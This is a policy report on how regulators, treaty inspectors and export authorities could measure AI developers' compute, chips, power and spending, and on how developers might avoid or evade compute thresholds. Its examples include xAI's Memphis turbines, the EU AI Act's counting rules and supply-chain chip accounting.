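# Measuring hidden compute and capital at AI developers, and how the measures are gamed

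## What is counted, who might hide it, and from whom

AI developers train and run their models on large collections of specialised chips in data centres. Governments have begun to write rules that depend on how much computation a developer performs or how many advanced chips a company buys, and investors are interested in the same figures. Most of those figures come from the companies themselves. An outsider who wants to check them has to estimate computing power from things that are harder to keep private, such as chip sales, buildings, electricity and spending. The methods borrow from arms control, export enforcement and accounting, and many have only been proposed.

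A small example comes from Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI set up a data centre in 2024, later known as Colossus 1, and powered it with on-site gas turbines. In January 2025 xAI applied for an air permit for 15 turbines. In April the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group that now represents the civil rights organisation NAACP in a suit against xAI, obtained aerial photographs that showed 35. The mayor of Memphis answered that only 15 were running. The group then arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, and by its account in *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* the images showed more than 30 turbines running.

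The application went to a county health department concerned with smog from turbines, but a dispute over chips could easily run the same way: one party declares a number, another counts objects from outside, the first replies that the extra objects are idle, and someone checks that claim with a better instrument. The photographs could not show how much computing was inside. The group put the turbines' combined capacity at 422 megawatts (MW) in *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. OECD's *Elon Musk's xAI Faces Environmental Backlash Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines* (2024), an AI-generated summary, says the site had 100,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips as of August 2024. At roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, those would need 100 MW. The other 322 MW could mean more chips by the following April, spare turbines, or turbines running well below their maximum.

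### Four audiences for a declaration

What a party would want to hide depends on who is asking. A developer that reports to a regulator would mostly want to hide the size of a training run. EU law attaches duties to models whose training took more than 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set its threshold at 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists the EU duties, which require the developer to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Complying takes money and staff time. A domestic regulator can usually get access to the developer's premises and employees, so an outright lie is risky, and the developer would probably argue over what belongs in the count instead.

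States under an agreement would have more to hide and better means of hiding it. A government can, for example, suppress whistleblowers in a way that few companies can. No treaty limiting AI development exists yet, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how compliance with one could be checked. The motive for cheating is the fear that restraint by one side alone would give the other a strategic advantage. An inspector would have to establish that the declared work is what the state claims, that all computing time at known data centres is accounted for, and that nobody has an undeclared data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The paper focuses on violations on the scale of thousands of chips over several months.

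A refusal to be inspected is hard to interpret because even an honest state may have reasons to refuse. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic data on the location or capacity of chips could leak other sensitive information. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, as nuclear non-proliferation does. That presumption would work better if the inspection method protected sensitive information, but the methods meant to do this are the least mature.

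A chip buyer dealing with an export authority often needs to hide that chips are gone. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so a buyer who passes chips on needs paperwork that places them somewhere else. The Wire China, a news magazine, describes a plea agreement in which a buyer named Hsu arranged to purchase over 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo. Lenovo said the customer had "falsified their identity, paperwork, and compliance assurances". An export authority looks for declared chips that are missing, whereas a regulator who suspects a developer looks for chips that were never declared. The same site visit can serve both purposes, though an empty room that would reassure the regulator would alarm the export authority.

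A company that reports to investors could have reasons to err in either direction. It might overstate its computing power to look like a leader. It might also hide debt by placing a data centre in a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own or finance one asset, often off the sponsor's balance sheet. Even accurate accounts would not be enough for a regulator, because they record costs and obligations and need not record operations. They are still an easy cross-check, because if a company inflates a figure for investors and shrinks it for a regulator, the two documents can be compared.

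A regulator may already have information that the public lacks. xAI publicly acknowledged 27 unpermitted turbines for its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, as of January 2026. Reporters later obtained emails between Mississippi's environmental regulator and xAI's consultants through a public records request and counted 59 in them, as Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* described in July. Some of the difference may be turbines that arrived after January.

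### Operations, speed and who holds the chips

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total number of FLOP used in training measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the capacity of a chip or a cluster of chips. People often confuse the two. Heim and Koessler illustrate the relation with Nvidia's A100, an older chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at that rate for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the total for the run.

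They call this a simplification. It leaves out utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that a workload achieves, which matters a great deal for measurement. Chips in a training run do not sustain their rated speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 40% utilisation, the A100 performs about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a week.

Developers own a mix of old and new chips, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses computing capacity as a number of H100s. If an H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, an A100 counts as about 0.31 H100e. The conversion can be slightly misleading because two chips with the same arithmetic speed can differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data with other chips, and both affect the utilisation that a large run will reach.

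The Memphis photographs also show why capacity and use need separate measurements. The thermal images showed how many of the turbines in the aerial photographs were running. A chip count, like the aerial photographs, measures only capacity. Thirty thousand H100s might be training a new model, answering customers' questions with an old one, or sitting in crates. As Heim and Koessler point out, the revoked US order covered both use and capacity. It required reports on large training runs and on computing clusters above a certain capacity, whatever the owner did with them.

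A developer can also use chips that it does not own. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction as a way around checks based on where chips are or where they were shipped. For years, US export law did not stop Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips from renting time on them in Southeast Asia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, Asia Times reported. In November the Commerce Department announced its own rule on remote access.

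The gap between owner and user can also arise inside one corporate group. An xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought the old power-plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, that now powers Colossus 2 across the state line in Tennessee. An analyst searching one state's records for xAI's name could miss the power site. The usual countermeasure is an aggregation rule, which adds together related companies, accounts or training runs before applying a threshold.

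### Proxies and how they fail

All of these quantities are proxies, meaning they can be observed and used to infer something that cannot be observed directly. Proxies are often chained, and the uncertainty grows with each step. An analyst may estimate chips from megawatts, and operations from chips. A regulator then takes the operations as a sign of what the model can do, and the model's abilities as a sign of the danger.

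A proxy can miss cases that matter and flag cases that don't. Heim and Koessler accept that training compute makes both errors as a proxy for risk, because some models with very large training runs may pose little concern and some small ones could be dangerous. Lowering a compute threshold catches more risky models but also flags more harmless ones. They would therefore use the threshold only as a first filter to decide whom the regulator looks at more closely, and leave the choice of safeguards to later tests. A false alarm then does little harm, but risky models below the threshold still get no closer look.

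These errors would occur even if everybody were honest. Once a number has consequences, people also try to influence it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down when the authorities rely on it for control, which economists now call Goodhart's law.

How much damage gaming does depends on what a developer must give up to change the measured number. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is fairly robust, because a developer that cuts the computation in a run will generally get a less capable, and therefore less risky, model. This seems right for total compute, but the argument is weaker when only some of the compute is counted. They would count only the main training run ("pre-training") and leave out the later refinement of the model ("post-training"), though they cite estimates that refinement can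 improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Under that rule, a developer could shift effort to post-training and give up little. A count of turbines is even easier to game, because a data centre can take the same power from the grid.

The law permits some of this behaviour. Avoidance stays within the letter of a rule, while evasion breaks the rule and conceals the breach. Structuring means splitting one activity into parts that each stay below a threshold. It can be avoidance or evasion, depending on whether the rule has an aggregation clause.

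It may take a long time to settle whether an arrangement is avoidance or evasion. On his weblog, the software developer Simon Willison quotes a webinar speaker who argued that xAI needed no permits for its Memphis turbines because "temporary" sources may stay in place for up to 364 days. xAI argued in court that its Mississippi turbines were exempt as "mobile" sources. On 30 October 2026 a federal judge rejected that reading and let the NAACP's suit proceed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The judge has not yet decided whether xAI owes any penalty. Even if xAI loses, the case would fit the definition of evasion poorly, because the turbines stood on flatbed trailers in plain view. Hsu's purchase fits the definition well, because false papers covered an illegal sale. The distinction is useful because a legislature can respond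 to avoidance by rewriting the rule, while evasion calls for inspectors and penalties.

### From operations to chips, megawatts and dollars

Converting a legal threshold into physical terms takes three assumptions: an H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, a training run achieves 40% utilisation, and each chip needs about 1 kilowatt, including its share of servers, networking and cooling. These are round numbers, and a real cluster could differ from any of them by half or more. The number of chips is the total FLOP divided by the product of chip speed, utilisation and training time in seconds.

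A run of 10^25 FLOP over 100 days needs about 2,900 chips and 3 MW. Each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP over the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days.

Chip prices vary by seller and year. Hsu's agreement was for just over 7,000 chips at around $160 million, or about $23,000 each. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The table uses the lower price, and the higher one would add about 30% to the figures in its last column.

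| Training run | H100s | Power | Energy | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP in 100 days | 2,900 | 3 MW | 7 GWh | $67 million |
| 10^25 FLOP in a year | 800 | 0.8 MW | 7 GWh | $18 million |
| 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 29,000 | 29 MW | 69 GWh | $670 million |
| 10^26 FLOP in a year | 8,000 | 8 MW | 69 GWh | $180 million |

The figures are sensitive to the assumptions. At 20% utilisation, every number in the table doubles. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the power and energy columns rise by half and the others don't change. With A100s instead of H100s, the smallest 100-day run would take about 9,300 chips.

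A developer willing to wait can shrink three of the four columns. Stretching a 10^26 FLOP run from 100 days to a year cuts the chips, megawatts and purchase price by almost three quarters. Total FLOP and energy stay the same, because energy is power multiplied by time, just as FLOP is speed multiplied by time. A year of electricity meter readings therefore comes closer to measuring training than a photograph of a substation does, although the meter cannot separate training from other work.

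Thresholds on different quantities therefore apply to different parties. A rule that applied above 10 MW would cover the 100-day version of the 10^26 run but miss the year-long version. A cluster of 29,000 chips that only serves customers would exceed limits on chips, power and spending, but not a limit on training. A developer that rents its chips would never exceed a limit on chip purchases, however many it used.

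The Commerce Department's November rule, described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, uses another measure. Its licence requirement depends partly on whether a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000 with 16-bit numbers, so the threshold is about 750 chips. A cluster that size would need more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. The 100,000 H100s attributed to Colossus 1 in 2024 could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 29 days.

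People who work on the problem disagree about which of these quantities deserves the most weight. Some would count the computation used in training, and others would follow chips from the factory to their owners, look for buildings, power and heat, or trace the money. Sceptics argue that any published threshold gives developers a reason to arrange their affairs to stay below it. Each view has a good case, but their proponents disagree about whether a declared data centre can hide a training run, whether counts stay reliable under deliberate deception, and how much computing power could stay hidden.

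## The case for counting the computation used in training

Nobody can reliably measure how dangerous an AI model is, especially before the model exists. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators deciding which models to examine should instead count the operations in each training run. Regulators can get that number early and cheaply, and it roughly indicates what the finished model will be able to do.

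Three correlations link the computation used in training to the danger a model poses. The first is described by scaling laws, regular relationships that researchers have found between the computation in a training run and the model's loss, a measure of the errors it makes when predicting data. Second, models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. Third, more capable models can do more harm in the wrong hands, and more people come to depend on them, so their failures do more damage. None of these correlations is perfect. Loss falls fairly smoothly as computation grows, but skill at a particular task can appear suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its first versions got almost no arithmetic right, and accuracy jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

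Training compute is only a first filter, but it is available earlier than better proxies. No one can test what a model can do until it is trained, or count its users until it is released. A developer can calculate training compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway to budget for tens of thousands of chips. Training compute is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, which a developer could probably lower without making the model much weaker. And a cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data.

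Training compute also tracks cost, so a threshold based on it keeps small organisations out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and $70 million for 10^26, assuming $1.80 an hour for an H100, which they call optimistic. At 40% utilisation, the same hourly rate gives about $125 million for the larger run. Few universities or start-ups could pay even the smallest of these sums. A fixed threshold will exclude fewer of them over time, however, because the computation that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that pace, a $70 million run would cost about $7 million after seven years.

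Regulators in other fields use similar filters. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms take on extra duties when they reach 45 million monthly EU users. Heim and Koessler would let the compute threshold directly trigger a few precautions, such as strong security during training, which the developer could drop if later tests showed they were unnecessary. Most AI rules would not depend on compute, since small models can also infringe copyright or discriminate against job applicants.

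### Thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first compute threshold. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had crossed that threshold by the end of 2024. Biden's successor revoked the order in January 2025.

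In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He wrote that the debate was about whether to regulate by cost and computation or by a system's actual risks. In 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its threshold is also 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the developer adds later. Its stricter requirements apply only to companies above a revenue limit.

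The EU threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, in the version consolidated on 27 July 2026, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may contest the presumption by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced models, but it bears the burden of proof and must meet its obligations while the Commission decides.

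The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. They set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose, and its developer must provide documentation and have a copyright policy. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

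The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it should consider, one of which allows officials to infer training compute from estimated cost, training time or energy consumption. Officials with no access to a developer's records could therefore build a case from the same proxies that outside analysts use.

Several proposed international agreements would ban training above a computation limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give a numerical limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) sets the lowest, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) sets a somewhat higher one. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) share the highest.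 The last column of the table assumes 40% utilisation.

| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | H100s needed to reach the ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 290 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | 2,900 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 |

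In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission when the computation used to train a model reaches a set threshold. Two of these proposals would require a licence at that same threshold, and the other two would ban anything above it. Scher and colleagues would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, but the other three proposals would not.

Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would also cap the speed of a computing cluster, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s respectively, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the lower cap would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed cap would stop a developer long before the ban on total computation did. At the higher cap, the same run would take about nine and a half months.

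### How the EU count works

A developer has to make its first estimate before the large pre-training run begins, because that is when it allocates its chips. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, the developer has to keep tracking the compute it actually uses for as long as it develops the model.

Most of the computation that contributes to the model's abilities counts, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by another model), unless that data is publicly accessible. Computation used to generate discarded data also counts, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must include the computation for all 100. If a developer builds on an existing model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), it adds the computation that produced them.

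The developer can leave several potentially large items out of its count. It need not include safety tests, failed experiments with synthetic data, or research that only taught its staff how to train more efficiently. It can also omit the training of helper models, such as the reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. If it distils a small model from a larger one, it can omit the larger model's training.

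A developer can estimate the total from its hardware or from the model's design. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. Using this method and assuming 50% utilisation, the European Commission estimates that a model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation, and at 35% the total would be about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

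The design method estimates compute from the model's size and training data, so it needs no chip data. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters (adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) used in training. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

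Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10^25. To produce some of the data, the developer had an existing model of the same size write 2 trillion tokens and kept a tenth of them. Writing a token takes only two operations per parameter, so this adds 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add another 8 × 10^23. The total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer has to notify the Commission. It would not have to if only pre-training counted, as Heim and Koessler recommend.

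The result is less exact than the example suggests. The Commission asks for the figure to two significant digits, but a developer may use any method that it judges accurate to within 30%. A run honestly forecast at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could use 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within that margin. This would put it above the notification threshold of 10^25, which is why the duty to keep tracking matters. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the permitted error is 3 × 10^25, or three times the threshold.

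All operations count equally, however many bits each number has, but the American export rule on remote access multiplies a chip's speed by bit length. Chips process 8-bit numbers considerably faster than 16-bit numbers, so an auditor who applied the 16-bit speed to an 8-bit run would undercount the operations.

The rules for modified models depend on who modifies them. The Commission treats everything the original developer does after the start of the large pre-training run as work on the same model, so the compute for every update counts toward one total, even if the developer calls an update a new model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary. That company then has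 duties only for its modification, unless the original was a systemic-risk model (the EU's term for models presumed to have high-impact capabilities), in which case the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

A modifier may have no way to learn the original total. For such cases, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives fallback values of a third of 10^23 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 FLOP for systemic-risk ones. Performing the second amount of computation would take about 960 H100s 100 days, so a modifier can do a lot of work on a powerful model before the duties pass to it.

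### Where training compute loses touch with ability

Heim and Koessler gave three reasons for counting only pre-training. Scaling laws describe pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. Developers also fine-tune so often that measuring again each time would be a burden. They wrote in mid-2024, before OpenAI released o1, a model that uses extra computation to reason before it answers.

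*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues including Heim, concluded that the link between pre-training computation and ability had already weakened. Models now gain ability from computation at the time of use, from data that other models generate, and from self-play, in which a model learns by practising against itself. Frequent updates also make it hard to tell a new model from a revised one. The study recommends counting all computation that directly adjusts the released model, with specific exceptions.

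It is hard to tell how far this shift has gone. Of the reasoning-model developers that Erben and colleagues considered, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods. The researchers relied partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies, and they say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

Even a complete count of training compute would become a weaker guide to a model's abilities each year, because algorithms improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in two and a half years, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the largest training runs have also grown about fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more models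 over time, many of them well behind the leaders. By the end of 2024, about 20 models already appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues would aim the threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of a fixed level of ability. That would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but only if the threshold rises regularly. The Commission has the power to change it, but the July 2026 text still sets it at 10^25. The drawback of a rising threshold is that a new model could escape notification even though it is as capable as an older one that required it. This seems acceptable if regulators mainly want early warning of new abilities. A rising threshold is less suitable for a treaty meant to prevent anyone from having a particular ability.

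### Four gaps and their proposed repairs

A developer can stay below a training compute threshold by doing work that the definition of training compute omits, or by reaching the same ability with fewer operations. A better counting rule can fix the first problem, but for the second a regulator can only lower the threshold or measure something other than training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that create one or both problems and propose a fix for each.

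The main problem with fine-tuning is that it may go uncounted. Executive Order 14110 left unclear whether it counted, so a developer could have stopped below the threshold and called the rest of the training fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. They base the figure on data from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. Measured loss in that data varies by about 1%, so they treat a 2% fall, which requires 14.4% more training, as the smallest improvement that is clearly real. The allowance would spare the people behind more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

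The 15% rule relies on loss, which is an average over all kinds of text, so it can miss large gains on particular tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original computation. The EU and California avoid this problem for original developers by counting all of their fine-tuning. For other companies, the EU allows one third, more than twice Pistillo and Villalobos's 15%.

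Model reuse is a harder problem to fix. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos also include kickstarting and reincarnation, two reinforcement learning techniques in which a new system learns from an earlier one. They estimate that reuse can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten, and worry that a developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student below the threshold. They suggest that a regulator could either cover every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, whether or not the teacher is public, or lower the threshold tenfold for models trained through reuse, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU.

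The factor of ten is probably too high as a general rule. Some of the evidence for it concerns how much smaller the student is than its teacher, rather than how much computation distillation saves over training an equally good model from scratch. In the one direct comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less computation, a factor of 2.5. Covering a student whenever its teacher is covered seems better because it requires no estimate of savings, though an inspector would have to find out that the teacher exists. In 2025 the Commission instead let developers leave the teacher's training out of the count. Developers must still count the computation the teacher uses to generate private training data, and the Commission can still designate a capable student on other grounds.

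Model expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger one. In published experiments, this used 20% to 76% less computation than training from scratch. Many of the experiments used small models such as BERT, a Google language model from 2018, so the savings at the size of today's leading models are uncertain. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold for expanded models from 10^25 FLOP to 5 × 10^24, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. The EU already requires developers to count the computation behind any weights they start from, so a lower threshold would matter only for an expanded model whose total, including the original model's training, is below 10^25 FLOP.

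The last technique moves computation from training to use. A model can produce many answers and pick the best, or reason at length before it replies. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation per request can make up for about 100 times less training computation. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more computation per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training computation. They propose converting the extra computation per request into an equivalent amount of training computation. A model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP that ran with 1,000 times the normal computation per request would then count as about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

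This repair looks the least workable of the four. The computation used in training is a fixed total by the time a model is released, but an operator can change the computation used per request at any time, and differently for each customer. The regulator would also have to watch hundreds of smaller models. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that heavy computation on every request is expensive, which limits its appeal for a product with many users. The cost would be less of an obstacle for someone who needs a strong system for only a few tasks.

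### The share of development that final runs take up

Even a definition with no gaps would cover only the training of a particular model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of a developer's spending such a definition would leave out. When the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, they disclosed what they had spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the companies' final training runs, including post-training, from the number of operations used to train each model, and compared the results with an earlier Epoch estimate for OpenAI.

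| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's.

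These are also shares of spending. Final runs' share of operations is probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. If experiments ran at half the utilisation of final runs, final runs would still account for less than half of operations, at about 18% for OpenAI and 37% for MiniMax.

A threshold on final runs therefore misses most of the work through which a developer learns to build better models. The EU's count includes some of this work, because it covers the generation of private synthetic data, but it expressly excludes exploratory research. That exclusion is reasonable for a regulator concerned with released products, because an experiment that staff only learned from does not make an existing model more dangerous. Excluding research may even be an advantage. A company that copies a leader's methods can skip much of the research, so a threshold on total research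 spending would miss that company, whereas a threshold on final runs treats both companies alike.

The omission matters more under a treaty meant to slow AI development as a whole. A state could keep every final run below the limit while spending several times as much computation on finding better methods, which would make those runs more powerful. Scher and colleagues' proposal to monitor any group of more than 16 H100s would at least cover the machines used for such research.

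A per-model threshold can also miss a company that trains several medium-sized models. MiniMax's final runs cost about $32 million in total. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, both within the ranges that Denain and Wu used, that buys about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP across all the models the company released in 2025. Probably none of them crossed the EU threshold, unless Hailuo 02 was near the top of its range. An analyst who judged the size of MiniMax's computing operation from its largest run would have underestimated it several times over.

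## The case for counting chips from factory to owner

A threshold on training runs misses experiments, synthetic data and medium-sized models. A count of chips would cover them because they all need chips, and it could also reveal something about a developer that declares nothing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors should follow chips and their supply chain rather than rely on detecting secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a cheating state may not need a conspicuous building. Chips are also closer to the activity that an agreement would regulate, and only a few companies can make them. Scher and Thiergart would watch buildings too, but they expect the chip count to be more reliable.

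Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar view by asking which checks still work as the permitted amount of computing shrinks. Hidden facilities become much harder to find, because a small data centre looks like any other commercial building. Tracking new chips does not get much harder, because inspectors follow each chip individually, whether it ends up among a hundred others or a hundred thousand. If the tracking works, inspectors need to search for hidden facilities only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach them afterwards.

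### Few firms at each stage

AI chip production begins with lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processor dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply the processor with data. TSMC then joins dies and memory into one package, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody else can do this at comparable scale or quality. Server makers install the packages in machines, which then go to many buyers.

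| Stage | Main firms | What an inspector could count | What could escape the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | EUV machines and their locations | Chips made with older machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Wafers and working dies | Dies from factories closed to inspectors |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks sold to each customer | Stacks already in storage |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips | Chips packaged elsewhere |
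| Server assembly | Many | Serial numbers and first buyers | Later resale |

Comparing counts from different stages can reveal undeclared chips. Suppose a chip needs five memory stacks, and the memory makers deliver 5 million stacks for it in a year, but the packaging company reports only 900,000 finished chips. Those chips account for 4.5 million stacks. The other 500,000 must be in storage, scrapped, or in up to 100,000 undeclared chips. To hide those chips, someone would have to falsify records at several companies, probably in more than one country.

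Packaging and memory are better places to count chips than fabrication. They were the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while processor dies were not. Spare dies are of little use without memory and packaging capacity.

Koopmanschap and Barten would have inspectors track every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. Authorities would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. As a last resort, they could stop all production, which is feasible because there are so few factories. A secret factory for leading AI chips is unrealistic today because it would have to be too large and complex. If agreements later need to cover much smaller amounts of computing, a cheat might need only a simpler factory, but Koopmanschap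 and Barten expect that factory to remain easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

Their argument is weaker for chips made in China, because an inspector at a TSMC plant would learn little about them. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese chip companies have supplied about 904,000 H100e in total. That is between 4% and 5% of the world's stock. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately assess only technical feasibility and leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the main difficulty for these chips.

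### Chip accounting and its nuclear counterpart

Once someone knows how many chips the factories made, finding out how many are missing is a subtraction:

residual = produced − retired − located

"Retired" chips have failed or been scrapped, and "located" chips are those an inspector or analyst has found. The method works for a single company as well as for the world. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites, which leaves a residual of 50,000.

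A residual is a reason to ask questions, but it can be large even if everyone is honest. Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with the same problem. For each plant, they take the nuclear material present at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. The difference, which they call "material unaccounted for", is seldom zero, because every measurement has error and some material sticks to pipes and filters.

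The error becomes a serious problem in large plants. A plant that separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel can handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough to make a bomb. Suppose the plant processes its plutonium in 100 batches of 80 kg and measures each with a typical error of 1%, or 0.8 kg. If the errors are random, many cancel, and the total error grows with the square root of the number of batches. After 100 batches it is about ten times 0.8 kg, or 8 kg. If the scale always reads 1% low, the errors add up to 80 kg over the year, enough for ten bombs.

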